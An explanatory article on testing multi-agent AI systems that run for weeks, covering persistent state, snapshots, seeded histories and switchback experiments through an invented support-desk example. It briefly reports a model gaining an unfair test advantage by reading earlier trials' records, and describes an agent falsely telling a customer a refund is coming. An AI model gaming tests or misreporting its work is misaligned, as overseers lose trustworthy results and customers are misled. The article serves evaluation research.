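# Evaluating long-lived multi-agent AI systems: persistent state, reproducibility, observability and cost

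## Persistent state and what single-call tests take for granted

Evaluating long-lived multi-agent AI systems means testing groups of AI agents that run for days or weeks, keep records from one task to the next, and work in the same files and databases. The methods come mostly from testing single language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. In such a test, a tester sends the model a prompt, the model returns an answer, and a person or a program scores the answer. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tests with a scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared.

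An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It can query a database, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to choose its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, carries out the tool calls, stores notes and schedules the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. One of the company's models scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 95% after staff fixed faulty grading and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

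Agent benchmarks test whether an agent finishes a whole task, and the grader inspects what the agent leaves behind, such as repaired code or a changed database entry. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with older benchmarks that check a label or a multiple-choice response. In an ensemble, or multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or share an environment, so the others work next with whatever one agent leaves behind.

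Suppose a software company has three agents run its support desk for a month. The triage agent reads each new ticket, sets its priority and assigns it. The repair agent investigates faults and changes customers' settings. The billing agent issues credits and refunds. All three read and write one ticket queue, each keeps its own notes, and nobody resets the queue or the notes during the month. If the company adds a test ticket on day 30, such as a complaint about a double charge, the result depends on both the agents and what earlier tickets have left in the queue and the notes.

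### What counts as persistent state

Persistent state is everything that survives from one task or session to the next and can affect later behaviour. This excludes a log file that no agent will ever open again, because it affects nothing, and a half-formed plan that the repair agent follows for its next step but loses when the task ends.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, makes much the same distinction. It calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state it built up before the current prompt or task. A billing agent that runs once a night and reads its old notes is always-on by this definition, while one that runs continuously but erases everything between requests is not.

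The most obvious kind of state is private memory, such as the billing agent's note that a customer prefers credit to a refund. Shared files and databases also hold state. In the ticket queue, for example, a priority that the triage agent sets on Monday decides what the repair agent does on Tuesday. A task ledger records open work, for instance that a customer's data migration has reached step two of four and needs a check on Thursday. Permissions and credentials are state as well, though few people would call them memories. Examples include the access token that lets the billing agent pay out up to €200 and a manager's temporary approval of larger sums during an outage.

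Messages in flight are easy to forget. If the triage agent has sent an escalation that the repair agent has not yet read, a copy of both agents' notes will not show it. Memory writes can be in flight too. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measures the running costs of ten memory systems and reports that when new sessions arrive faster than a system can process the old ones, the system must either hold back queries until the writes finish or answer from stale memory.

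The last kind of state is commitments to outsiders, such as the billing agent's email telling a customer that a refund will arrive by Friday. Ding and colleagues treat these commitments as a separate layer because the consequence lies outside the system and only its record lies inside. Restoring the old database does not unsend the email, and the customer will still expect the refund. Restoring can even cause a duplicate payment. The survey describes agents that, after restarting from a saved copy, word a request slightly differently from before, so the outside service treats it as new and pays again.

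### Six questions about any item of state

Listing the kinds of persistent state shows a tester where to look. Ding and colleagues propose six questions for judging what a given item can do. Suppose on day 6, during an outage, a manager tells the repair agent that one customer, a dairy, can have its outage credit without the usual review. The repair agent writes in the queue: "Dairy account: approve credits without review." The table applies the six questions to that note as it stands on day 20.

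| Axis | Question | The note on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits this item to influence an action? | A manager's message about a single outage, now over |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools, periods or groups may use it? | One credit for one customer, though the billing agent now applies it to every credit the dairy requests |
| Mutability | Can anyone revise, replace or lock it, and does it fade? | All three agents can edit it, and it has no expiry date |
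| Provenance | Which source, time and chain of changes produced it? | The repair agent's paraphrase of a message that is no longer in its context |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo what followed from it? | Deleting the note takes a second; getting the credits back means asking the dairy for money |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment? | It started as a fact about day 6 and now works as a policy |

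The survey notes that the axes overlap. An item's authority is hard to establish without provenance, and it matters more the more directly the item triggers action. The axes are useful because a note can be an accurate record and still fail on several of them. The billing agent would pass a recall test, which checks whether it can find the dairy note. The survey gives a similar case in which a stored preference for fast checkout builds up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

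Ding and colleagues also write an item of state as a record with eight fields: the value, one field for each axis, and a time stamp. They find that most memory systems explicitly store only the value. By their coding, 160 of the 435 works deal with mutability and 72 with authority, but only 27 offer any way to roll back a decision caused by bad state. These counts describe one collection, not the whole field. But Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback and authority, so the shortage is unlikely to come from neglecting those topics.

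### Weights, context and history

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that turn a prompt into an answer. It is better to count them as part of the system's version than as persistent state, because ordinary use does not change them, although they fit the literal definition by lasting from task to task and affecting behaviour. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) states that no information persists in a language model between calls, and that what people call its memory is mostly outside storage that the harness pastes back into the prompt. Omri and colleagues make the same point by describing a progression from early systems that held their knowledge in weights, to later ones that could look things up in a fixed collection of documents, to long-running agents that look things up in a collection they write and can rewrite.

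The one exception to this boundary is that some experimental systems train small add-on sets of weights while the agent works. The run produces these weights, so they are part of its state.

The context is the text available to the model in the current call. State takes effect there, but the two can differ greatly in size and content. *FlowState* (2026) describes a harness that explicitly separates them. A repository keeps earlier requests and results in full, while the model receives an index of short summaries and a working selection that changes as the task goes on. An item can therefore stay in the repository for weeks without affecting anything until a request retrieves it.

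Context becomes state when something saves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that open files, partial plans and checkpoints vanish when the context resets unless the harness keeps them outside the prompt, which is how coding agents resume interrupted work. Two common ways to continue past a full context are compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary, and a reset, which starts a fresh context and passes on a handoff file. In its notes on harness design for long-running work, Anthropic says the drawback of a reset is that the handoff file must hold enough state for the next agent to continue. Later steps can't use anything the summary or handoff file leaves out unless another store has it.

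History is the sequence of events by which the ensemble reached its present state. Two histories can end in the same state. For example, the repair agent may close ticket A before or after ticket B, and the queue looks the same that evening. The same events in a different order can also lead to different states, as when the first solution that worked becomes the standard one in every agent's notes. A written record of history counts as state only if an agent can read it, so a "previous actions" field on each ticket is state, but the company's private audit log, which the agents can't read, is not.

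### Three hard cases

On day 10, the triage agent writes a weekly summary that quotes the code of a customer's office alarm. On day 12, the customer asks the company to delete a ticket that contains the code, and the repair agent deletes the ticket. The code remains in the state because it is also in the summary, which the triage agent reads every morning.

Memory software produces copies of this kind in ordinary use. A program such as mem0 shows a model some old memories along with the new messages, and the model writes new memories from both. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test run in which 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 of these derived memories. Deleted text also remains in unused database pages, index files and backups. The definition separates state from other leftover data fairly well. The summary is state because an agent reads it. A row in an unused database page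 may be a serious privacy problem, but it cannot affect behaviour until something, such as restoring a backup, makes it readable again.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with pairs of matching agents. One agent received a made-up secret, the harness built a summary, and the original record was then deleted. The other went through the same steps without receiving the secret. When asked once for the secret, the first agent gave it correctly in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% on a second set with unfamiliar wording. The second agent never did. The summary was simply the old records joined together word for word, so these figures mainly measure how often a small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) answers from text in its prompt. A more telling follow-up left only the secret's three parts in memory, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them.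 Three different models still put the secret together in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record brought recovery to zero, but the benchmark keeps a complete list of which summary came from which record, and few working systems could produce one.

On day 17, the company that provides the repair agent's model changes the model without telling anyone. The agent now behaves differently because the model version has changed, although its state, including every note, ticket and permission, is the same as the day before. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define such an update as one that materially affects what users experience without public disclosure. The update need not change the weights, since a provider can also alter the standing instructions, the safety filters or the rule that routes requests to different models. *Auditing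 a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which the model's name comes to refer to a different model or to none. After either kind of drift, earlier test results can no longer be relied on, and nothing in them shows this.

The support company may not be able to tell which version of a model it is using. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered model names, but only five document a name that a customer can use to stay on one fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which fixed version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed in use from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety documents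 describe.

The third case is a live news feed, which the triage agent reads to spot power cuts in the region. The feed changes daily and influences behaviour, but it counts among the outside events rather than the ensemble's state because the agents neither write it nor keep it. Once the triage agent copies a headline into the queue, the copy is state, and so is the bookmark for the last item the agent read. If the agents could post to the site, the site would become shared state as well. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to freeze the environment and to avoid websites that keep changing. That is sound advice for an afternoon's test, but over a month it would remove part of what the triage agent is there to respond to.

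### Notation for a single call and for an ensemble

For a single call, a short formula covers everything that can make a difference:

Y = f(version, input, chance)

Y is the answer. The version covers the weights and all the settings the provider and the harness fix in advance. Chance matters because a model usually draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so two calls with the same prompt can differ.

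An ensemble needs a second formula, because each step leaves something for the next:

S(t+1) = F(S(t), version, outside events, chance)

S(t) is the state at step t, and F stands for everything the agents and their tools do in one step. Outside events are new tickets, customers' replies and the news feed. Chance now also includes the order in which agents working in parallel finish.

The formula holds only if S(t) is complete. Persistent state is enough when a step ends between tasks, but if the step ends mid-task, S(t) must also include the agents' open contexts and unread messages. Otherwise, two support desks with the same S(t), version and events could behave differently because their contexts or messages differ, and a tester would attribute the difference to chance.

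A small nightly chance of error can accumulate when state persists. Suppose, for illustration, that each night's billing work has a 2% chance of adding a false rule to the queue, and that nothing removes false rules. A test that starts afresh every night would show an error rate of 2%. In the support desk, the chance that at least one false rule is in force after 30 nights is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

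A score for the month, finally, is a function of the whole path:

score = g(S(0), S(1), …, S(T))

On day 9 the billing agent charges a customer twice, and on day 11 it refunds the extra charge. The balance on day 30 is correct, but the customer's rent payment bounced on day 10. Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced and leave it free to choose its path, because agents often find valid routes that nobody planned for. This advice suits a coding task in a sealed environment, where the intermediate states affect nobody, but not an agent that serves live customers. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) reaches a similar position for memory alone. A sound memory store may hold outdated and contradictory entries, so inspecting single records cannot establish that the store is correct. The paper therefore defines correctness over the sequence of states. One of its conditions is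 that no revision may bring a replaced value back as the current one.

### Four assumptions and how the support desk breaks them

A tester who makes single calls seldom has to think about S, because the harness clears it before each one. With that come assumptions so familiar that test reports rarely state them: every trial has the same start, the trials are independent, nothing drifts between the first trial and the last, and the output shows what matters. (Strictly, a reset does nothing against drift at the provider's end. Short tests mostly escape it by being short.)

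**Same start.** Single-call tests assume that every run starts from the same state. Suppose the company compares the old version of the repair agent, tested on day 1, with a new version tested on day 30. By then the queue holds several hundred solved tickets, many with notes on what worked, and the new version may do better merely because it can read them. Restoring the queue from day 1 helps only partly, because the access tokens, private notes and customers' expectations are still those of day 30. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a checking agent tests this assumption by building each environment twice from a clean state and comparing the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. This is possible because the benchmark's builders created the whole environment, including the correspondents.

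**Independent trials.** Single-call tests assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. The company inserts twenty test tickets about double charges. The billing agent mishandles the first, writes its mistaken solution into the queue as a precedent, and then repeats the mistake on the other nineteen. The tester counts twenty failures, though nineteen are copies of the first. Leftover state can also raise a score. Anthropic's staff saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the record of code changes from earlier trials. In KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, the correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them. Zhu and colleagues cite this case as their reason for clearing all old state before each new task.

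A test can change an agent's memory even if it only asks a question, because some memory systems store a trace each time they retrieve an answer. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports a case in which an agent was asked for a user's former surname. The right answer was Johnson, but an early wrong answer, "20", had produced a series of traces that repeated it. After thirty further sessions that wrote nothing new, those traces filled the top five search results, and the agent answered "20". A tester who asks the billing agent about its refund rule every morning may therefore strengthen that rule in the agent's memory.

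**No drift.** Refund errors rise after day 17. The provider may have changed the model that day, or a note from day 16 may be misleading the billing agent. Because both S and the model version can change, the error count alone is not enough to identify the cause. A provider may well change a model within a month. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks used the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word to detect changes, and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services and at seven of the providers. These could not be confirmed because there was no independent record of what the providers had done. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not prevent such changes. Abraham and Bucknall explain that it reduces variation within one fixed version but does not guarantee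 that the same version will be there the next day.

**Single-call tests assume that the output shows what matters.** But a billing agent can close a ticket with "your refund is on its way" when the payment database contains no refund. Anthropic gives the same example with a flight booking, and therefore counts the state of the database as the outcome, not the agent's closing message. Even when the output contains what matters, the scoring program may miss it. When Saleh and colleagues asked two of their models for answers in a format that did not match the scoring program, the official score for recovering deleted secrets was zero, although the raw replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases for one model and 78 for the other.

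Checking the database catches the missing refund, but it does not catch a bad rule that the billing agent leaves in the queue while handling a ticket whose reply and payment are both correct. Eight days later, the triage agent applies that rule to another customer. A grader that looks at one ticket at a time gives the first ticket full marks and attributes the error on the second to the triage agent. This error cannot occur in benchmarks that reset between tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that WorkArena, OSWorld and AppWorld, three well-known benchmarks that set agents realistic office and computer tasks, check whether each task ended in the right state and then wipe the environment, which removes a bad rule before any later task could follow it.

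## Ways of holding state fixed

Suppose the support company wants to know whether a new version of its billing agent is better than the old one. Differences in the queue and notes could distort the comparison. A tester can try to prevent this in four ways: wipe the state before each test, load an artificial history, restart both versions from a saved copy of the real state, or let the versions take turns in the live system.

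### Resetting to empty

A reset normally erases whatever earlier attempts added and returns the environment to a small set of starting records. The environment isn't completely empty because an agent needs something to work on. A billing agent, for example, would have nothing to do without customers or payments.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test harness with 507 business tasks. For every attempt, the harness starts new copies of the programs that carry out the agent's tool calls and loads them with the task's initial records. One travel task begins with an open support ticket and a hotel booking whose list of special requests is empty. The agent can change records only through the tools that the task permits. When the conversation ends, the harness compares the records with the expected end state, then shuts the programs down,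 even if the run failed. Nothing else could have changed the records, so the tester can attribute their final state to that attempt.

Clean attempts are also easy to repeat. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times each on every task. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65% of its attempts. It solved 91% of the 507 tasks at least once, but only 128 of them (25%) all 20 times. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 65% success rate would pass all 20 attempts on about one task in 5,000. The tasks must therefore vary widely in difficulty, with some that GPT-5.4 solves nearly every time and others that it rarely solves. A tester could not conclude this if later attempts could read what earlier ones left behind.

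Like other benchmarks that wipe the environment between tasks, this one misses anything that takes time to develop. However many times the tester runs it, it measures only the support desk's first day.

### Seeding an artificial past

Testers can evaluate an agent on a later day without waiting for that day by writing the state that earlier days would have left and loading it. STATE-Bench, which Microsoft released in May 2026, uses this method. *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping. Each task has a database that already holds bookings, orders or carts, and a language model plays a customer with a particular problem. For tasks that change records, a program compares the final database with the correct one. For tasks about following a procedure or giving information, a judge model decides whether the agent followed the expected process. The simulated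 customer follows an exhaustive set of rules for each task, and Microsoft estimates that the customer adds only about 1% of variance to the results.

Microsoft first ran GPT-5.1 five times on each task without memory. The model completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and in travel only about 30% of tasks succeeded in all five runs. Microsoft believes that memory should reduce this inconsistency. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) reported in June an improvement of about 5% on STATE-Bench and a similar benchmark after the addition of procedural memory, which stores working procedures extracted from earlier attempts. A gain of that size would not eliminate most of the travel failures.

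Microsoft's code repository *STATE-Bench* (2026) contains two kinds of history. Its database records past events in the world, such as a flight somebody has already booked. Its memory track supplies records of earlier task attempts, from which a memory system can draw lessons. The agent under test made none of those attempts. This is useful for comparing memory systems because they all receive the same records, so none gains an advantage from easier earlier tasks.

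When testers invent an agent's past, they also know the right answer, even after many revisions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in StateMemBench, a set of 234 scenarios. Each scenario starts as a short program that sets values, revises them, adds exceptions and withdraws commitments, and running the program gives the correct final answer. Fan and colleagues also wrote programs that answer by simple, faulty rules, such as picking the most frequent value, and used them to find scenarios in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. A language model then turned each scenario's program into a conversation of 18 sessions, or about 38 in the longer set. When a memory system answers the closing question, the tester can tell whether it gave the current value, the outdated one or something else.

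With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, the best existing system gave the current answer in 20.5% of cases. The paper's own system, which records which facts replace or depend on others, reached 36.3%, though each figure comes from a single run. Better search would not fix all of these failures. On a version of another benchmark, LongMemEval, that puts every necessary fact into the prompt, the same model failed 36 of 306 questions. For 16 of the 36, judge models from two families both classified the cause as using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts in the prompt. Human annotators attributed failures to this cause less often than the judge models did, so 16 is probably an overestimate.

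There are good reasons to doubt that an invented history resembles one a system has accumulated by running. The StateMemBench conversations state every dependency, for example that a project with 1,600 annotators will need five external ones. Fan and colleagues did this on purpose, so that a failure could not come from missing an unstated link. In the support desk, the dairy's credit approval depends on the outage and ends with it, but nobody writes that down.

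Earned state also contains many entries that nobody asked for. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had silently created without the user's authorisation. Such entries carry the agent's own misreadings. A billing agent that tends to confuse invoice dates with payment dates will repeat that mistake throughout the queue, and it is the reader least likely to notice it later. If someone else writes the history, the writer's habits are no longer tied to the reader's. The format of the history also seems to matter. The survey cites a study in which memory systems tuned to one format of agent record collapsed on five others.

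*AMA-Bench* (2026) contains records of real agents at work, with questions written by experts, and synthetic records of any length, with questions generated by rules. If memory systems ranked the same on both sets, that would be some evidence that synthetic records are good enough for ranking. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the sets differ in their questions as well as their records.

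Evaluators can at least check that a task depends on the seeded history. For every test in *DolphinBench* (2026), an agent had to complete the task when given the relevant history and fail it without that history. This rules out tasks that an agent could solve by guessing, but it doesn't show that the history is realistic. Seeding is therefore useful for testing whether an agent can handle a particular problem, but a poor way to estimate how often the agent would create that problem itself.

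### Scoring what happens to the state

Most seeded tests score the agent's answer or the final records. AOEP-v0, a pilot protocol proposed by Ding and colleagues, instead scores how a memory system changes its state and whether it keeps what it would need to recover from bad state. The tester supplies a stream of events, and each system builds its own memory from them.

In one AOEP-v0 episode, a user sets a billing value. The system restarts and receives the same instruction again, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. An ordinary recall test passes the system if its final answer is right, but AOEP-v0 fails it if the deleted value remains in a summary or if the system wrote the value under a lapsed permission.

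To support these checks, each event carries, along with its text, an identifier that stays the same if the event arrives twice, links to any events it replaces or contradicts, and a rating of how far to trust its source. It also has a permission epoch, a counter that rises whenever someone's authority changes, and one of eleven operations, such as write, delete, quarantine or roll back. After the last event, the harness sends neutral questions that name only the item and the person concerned. It reconstructs the state from the answers and computes every check without a judge model.

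The protocol scores obligations and prohibitions separately. Obligations are things a system must do, such as recording a deletion, pointing out a conflict or logging a rollback. Prohibitions are things it must avoid, such as showing a deleted value. A single combined score would overrate a system that stores nothing, because it can't leak anything.

| System | Obligations met (of 15) | Prohibitions respected (of 41) |
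|---|---|---|
| A program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Raw text of all events, read in three different ways | 7 each | 40 each |
| A reimplementation of mem0's method, which extracts short facts | 4 | 38 |
| The mem0 package itself, in a local setup | 3 | 36 |

The pilot covered nine fault patterns. The three text stores found old events in different ways (by recency, by similarity, or by putting everything into the prompt), but they met the same seven obligations, the ones a reader can work out from text, such as whether a user deleted a value. They failed where the system needed to have kept a record, such as the current permission epoch or a list of rollbacks. Extracting facts gave worse results because it dropped permission and deletion details, and the mem0 setup still showed a deleted billing address. The gap remained when Ding and colleagues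 changed the reading model, added randomness to its answers, and used recordings of real calls to AppWorld's software.

The result is narrower than the table may suggest. Only the program that applied the protocol's own rules had the fields that the protocol checks, so its perfect score mostly confirms that the obligations are compatible with one another. The text stores used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might keep a usable ledger in its notes. Ding and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, which they have not run, that would add a permission epoch, a deletion ledger and a trust rating to a fact-extracting store and repeat the nine patterns. The pilot also provides little evidence about recovery itself, because a system meets the rollback obligation by logging the rollback, whether or not it could undo the damage. The survey found no work that reports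 how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what it costs.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the ensemble's state from which execution can restart. On day 30 the company copies everything, then starts the old billing agent from one copy and the new one from another. Both agents inherit the same tickets, notes and partly kept promises that the ensemble accumulated over a month of running. The company can repeat each continuation as often as it likes.

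A tester can easily save a single agent by waiting until it finishes a step, then copying its files and context. When several agents work at once, the copies come from different moments and may be inconsistent. Suppose agent A holds 10 credits, agent B holds none, and A sends 3 to B. If the tester saves A just before it sends and B just after it receives, the snapshot contains 13 credits, although there were never more than 10. If the tester saves A after it sends and B before it receives, the snapshot contains only 7, because it omits the message in transit. Similarly, after a restart, two agents may both own the same ticket, or no agent may own it.

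The company could avoid the problem by pausing all the agents, waiting until every message has arrived and then copying everything. That works if it controls the schedule, but customers keep writing during the pause, and the interruption changes which agent finishes first afterwards. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to save a consistent state while the work goes on. They assume that the participants share neither a clock nor memory, and that each channel between two of them delivers every message in the order sent, after some finite delay. Their method adds a special message, the marker, which has no effect on the work itself:

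1. Any agent can begin. It saves its own state and then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
2. An agent that receives a marker before it has saved its state does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
3. An agent that has already saved its state when a marker arrives records the contents of that channel: all the messages that came through it after the save and before the marker.
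4. Once every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel, the pieces together form the snapshot.

In the credit example, suppose A starts the snapshot and records its balance of 10 credits. It must send the marker before it sends the 3 credits, and the channel preserves order, so B receives the marker first and records a balance of 0. The total is 10. Now suppose B starts the snapshot and records 0 while the 3 credits are already on their way. A receives B's marker, records 7 and sends a marker back. The credits reach B before that marker, so B records them as the contents of the channel. The total is 7 + 0 + 3 = 10.

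Chandy and Lamport's condition for this is that the sender's saved state and the saved channel must reflect the same number of sent messages, and the receiver's saved state and the saved channel must reflect the same number of received messages. The faulty snapshot with 13 credits broke this rule because B's saved state included a message not yet sent in A's.

The saved state may never have existed. For example, A starts with 10 credits and B with 5. A saves 10, sends its marker, and then sends B 3 credits. B sends 2 credits to A before the marker arrives, then receives the marker and saves 3. A later records the 2 credits as in transit. The snapshot has A with 10, B with 3, and 2 in transit. The total of 15 is correct, but the ensemble was never in that state, because A had already sent its 3 credits when B sent its 2.

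The saved state could have occurred if B had sent first. Chandy and Lamport prove that this holds in general. Suppose two consecutive events occur in different participants, the first after its participant's save and the second before its participant's save. The marker rules guarantee that the second event did not receive a message sent by the first, so the two can be swapped without affecting anything else. Enough of these swaps produce a valid order of events that passes through the saved state and ends where the real one ended. A continuation can therefore start from the snapshot, but an investigator who wants to know what the agents held at 3 p.m. should not rely on it, because the saved state may never have occurred.

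The support desk does not quite satisfy the assumptions. Its agents share a ticket queue, so the queue must count as another participant, with its own saved state and markers. A call to an outside model cannot pass markers, so the harness must either wait for any call in progress to finish or cancel it and repeat it after the restart.

No snapshot includes the world outside the system. Ding and colleagues warn that running an agent from a restored copy can duplicate payments and restore permissions that the agent has already used. If a manager approved one large payment and the billing agent made it on day 31, the copy from day 30 still lists the approval as unused. They describe logging irreversible actions and, after a restart, giving the agent the recorded result instead of letting it send the request again. Some systems pair each step with a second one that cancels it, as a refund cancels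 a charge, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be cancelled.

The world outside a snapshot keeps changing. If the company opens a copy from day 30 on day 60, the copy contains expired access tokens and deadlines a month past. The provider may also have changed the model in between. And if ten continuations start from one snapshot, they cannot all write to the real dairy. The tester has to replace it with simulated customers or recorded replies, so part of the environment that developed through real operation is again made up by the tester.

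Even a perfect snapshot preserves only one history. If the billing agent happened to write a bad precedent into the queue on day 9, every continuation starts with it, and running a hundred more will not show how the versions compare in a month without it.

### Taking turns in the live system

The fourth method keeps the ensemble serving its real customers. In a switchback experiment, the tester divides time into blocks and randomly picks which version runs the whole system in each block. Ride-hailing companies test prices this way because a higher fare for half the riders would change how many drivers are free for the other half. A support desk that ran both billing agents side by side would have a similar problem, known as interference, because each agent would read the other's notes.

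*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a company that compares a fare of $2 per mile with one of $2.20. The company divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and randomly assigns a fare to each block, so the experiment contains only 20 random assignments. A support desk that randomly chose which version to run each day would have 30 random assignments in a month.

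An earlier condition can also affect later results, which is called carryover. A block at the higher fare leaves drivers in different places, where they start the next block. The standard remedy is a washout, which discards the first results after a switch on the assumption that the old condition no longer affects results after that. If a price can affect at most the next 200 requests, one that ended at request 1,000 may still affect request 1,200 but not request 1,201. Liu and Zhong's test keeps only stretches that ran under one condition throughout, and drops the beginning of each. If we also assume that nobody reacts in advance to a coming change, the test can address the total effect, which is the difference between always running the new condition and never running it.

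Another option is available when there are many separate regions. In *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments*, Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026) study the case where an influence lasts exactly one period. They randomly assign each region's next condition in a way that accounts for its previous one, which gives them comparable groups of regions that stay in the same condition from one period to the next. A company would need many support desks with separate queues to use this method.

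Carryover can make a helpful change look harmful. In *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, Pankratev (2026) simulated experiments in 200 regions over 24 hours, with each region randomly reassigned every hour and a true effect of +20. Each hour's result also depended on the conditions in the previous three hours, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scaled by an adjustable intensity. At intensity 1, the estimates fell to about +6. At intensity 3, a region treated after three untreated hours was 16 points below its untreated level, because it gained 20 and lost 3 × 0.6 × 20 = 36. A region that switched back after three treated hours was 36 points above that level. The average estimate at this intensity was between −18 and −20.

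More precise analysis then makes a wrong answer more likely to look statistically significant. In the simulated experiments, the most precise method found a significant effect with the wrong sign 38% of the time, compared with 11% for the plain comparison. Pankratev chose the intensities to make the reversal visible, so the simulations do not measure how common it is. But he cites an analysis of 890 effect curves from real experiments on a ride-hailing platform, in which 68% changed sign as the treatment continued.

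A reversal could happen in the support desk if the new billing agent writes careful notes, the old one writes muddled notes, and they work on different days. The old agent then works from the new agent's careful notes, while the new agent works from the muddled ones. If the quality of the notes affects performance enough, the better version gets the worse score.

A washout helps only with carryover that fades. A backlog of tickets may clear in a day, but a false rule in the queue stays until somebody removes it. Liu and Zhong also provide a test of how long carryover lasts, which tries longer and longer limits until it can no longer reject one. The test gives only a minimum duration, so it might show that notes still matter after five days but can't show that they stop mattering after ten. The company could delete the notes at every switch, which turns the experiment into a series of resets,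 or give each version notes that the other can't read. Even then, both versions would deal with the same customers, who remember what the other version promised.

### What the effect of a new version can mean

All four methods have the same limitation. A new version changes both how the agents act on the state they find and the state they leave for later. Holding the state fixed removes the second effect, which may be the one the new version was built to produce.

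Write Y(v, h) for the average score of version v when it starts from the state that history h produced. Three different quantities could then count as the effect of the new version:

- **The effect given one fixed history** is Y(new, h) − Y(old, h), with the same h for both. Restarting both versions from one snapshot estimates it.
- **The effect averaged over histories** is the mean of that difference over many histories from a stated source, such as thirty separate months of the old version.
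- **The total effect** lets each version build its own history. It is the mean of Y(new, H(new)) minus the mean of Y(old, H(old)), where H(v) is a history that version v produces.

Suppose the new billing agent reasons better but writes shorter notes, 40 words per ticket instead of the old agent's 200. The short notes leave out which invoice a credit was for and who approved it. The company runs each version for a month, several times, then tests both versions on the state each one produced. The invented figures below give the share of test tickets that each combination handles correctly.

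| | State with long notes, built by the old version | State with short notes, built by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 58% |
| New version | 76% | 66% |

With the state held equal, the new version scores 6 points higher on the long notes and 8 points higher on the short ones. But the total effect is 66 − 70, or −4 points, because the new version gains 6 points by reasoning better and loses 10 by having to work from its own notes. A tester who used only snapshots of the old desk would find the 6-point gain but miss the 10-point loss. The new version's notes could instead have raised its score if the long notes had buried the important facts and the short ones had made them easier to find.

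The average effect depends on which version produced the histories being averaged. It is 6 points over months produced by the old version, 8 over months produced by the new one and 7 over an equal mixture. The effect for any single month could be far from these averages. The value of a memory also depends on which agent uses it. *DolphinBench* found that memory systems rank differently when the agent changes. A result for one agent with one history may therefore not hold for a different agent or history.

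Published studies mix these quantities in ways that are easy to overlook. *DAEDALUS* (2026) tests a system in which agents set themselves practice tasks and store what they learn. For each method, the researchers built one memory bank and averaged five test runs over it. Each method therefore had its own history, as measuring a total effect requires, but only one. The reported margins of error reflect only chance variation in the test runs, and a second bank built the same way might have scored quite differently.

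*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) comes closer to measuring the total effect. It compares four memory configurations on a sequence of 500 programming tasks, running the whole sequence four times for each. One of the systems, TencentDB Agent Memory, keeps a single store per run, shared by all the software projects in the sequence. The experiment produced 8,000 task attempts in total, but only four separately accumulated histories per configuration.

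Other work deliberately isolates one part of the effect. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) holds the record of a task's progress fixed and varies only how strongly that record influences the agent, from text the agent may ignore to rules that block a forbidden action. Letta, which sells software for agents with memory, gives separate scores for how well an agent uses the memory it already has and how well it writes and repairs its own. In the invented example, the new billing agent would do better at using memory and worse at writing it.

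StateMemBench and AOEP-v0 take a middle approach, holding the incoming events fixed and letting each system build its own state from them. This captures the harm that poor notes cause, but the events cannot change in response to what the agent does. In the real support desk, a wrong refund on day 9 brings an angry ticket on day 10 that a better billing agent would not have received.

Alternation has a different weakness when carryover outlasts the washout, because both versions then work from a shared state that neither would have produced alone. The comparison applies to that mixed state, which will disappear once the company settles on one version.

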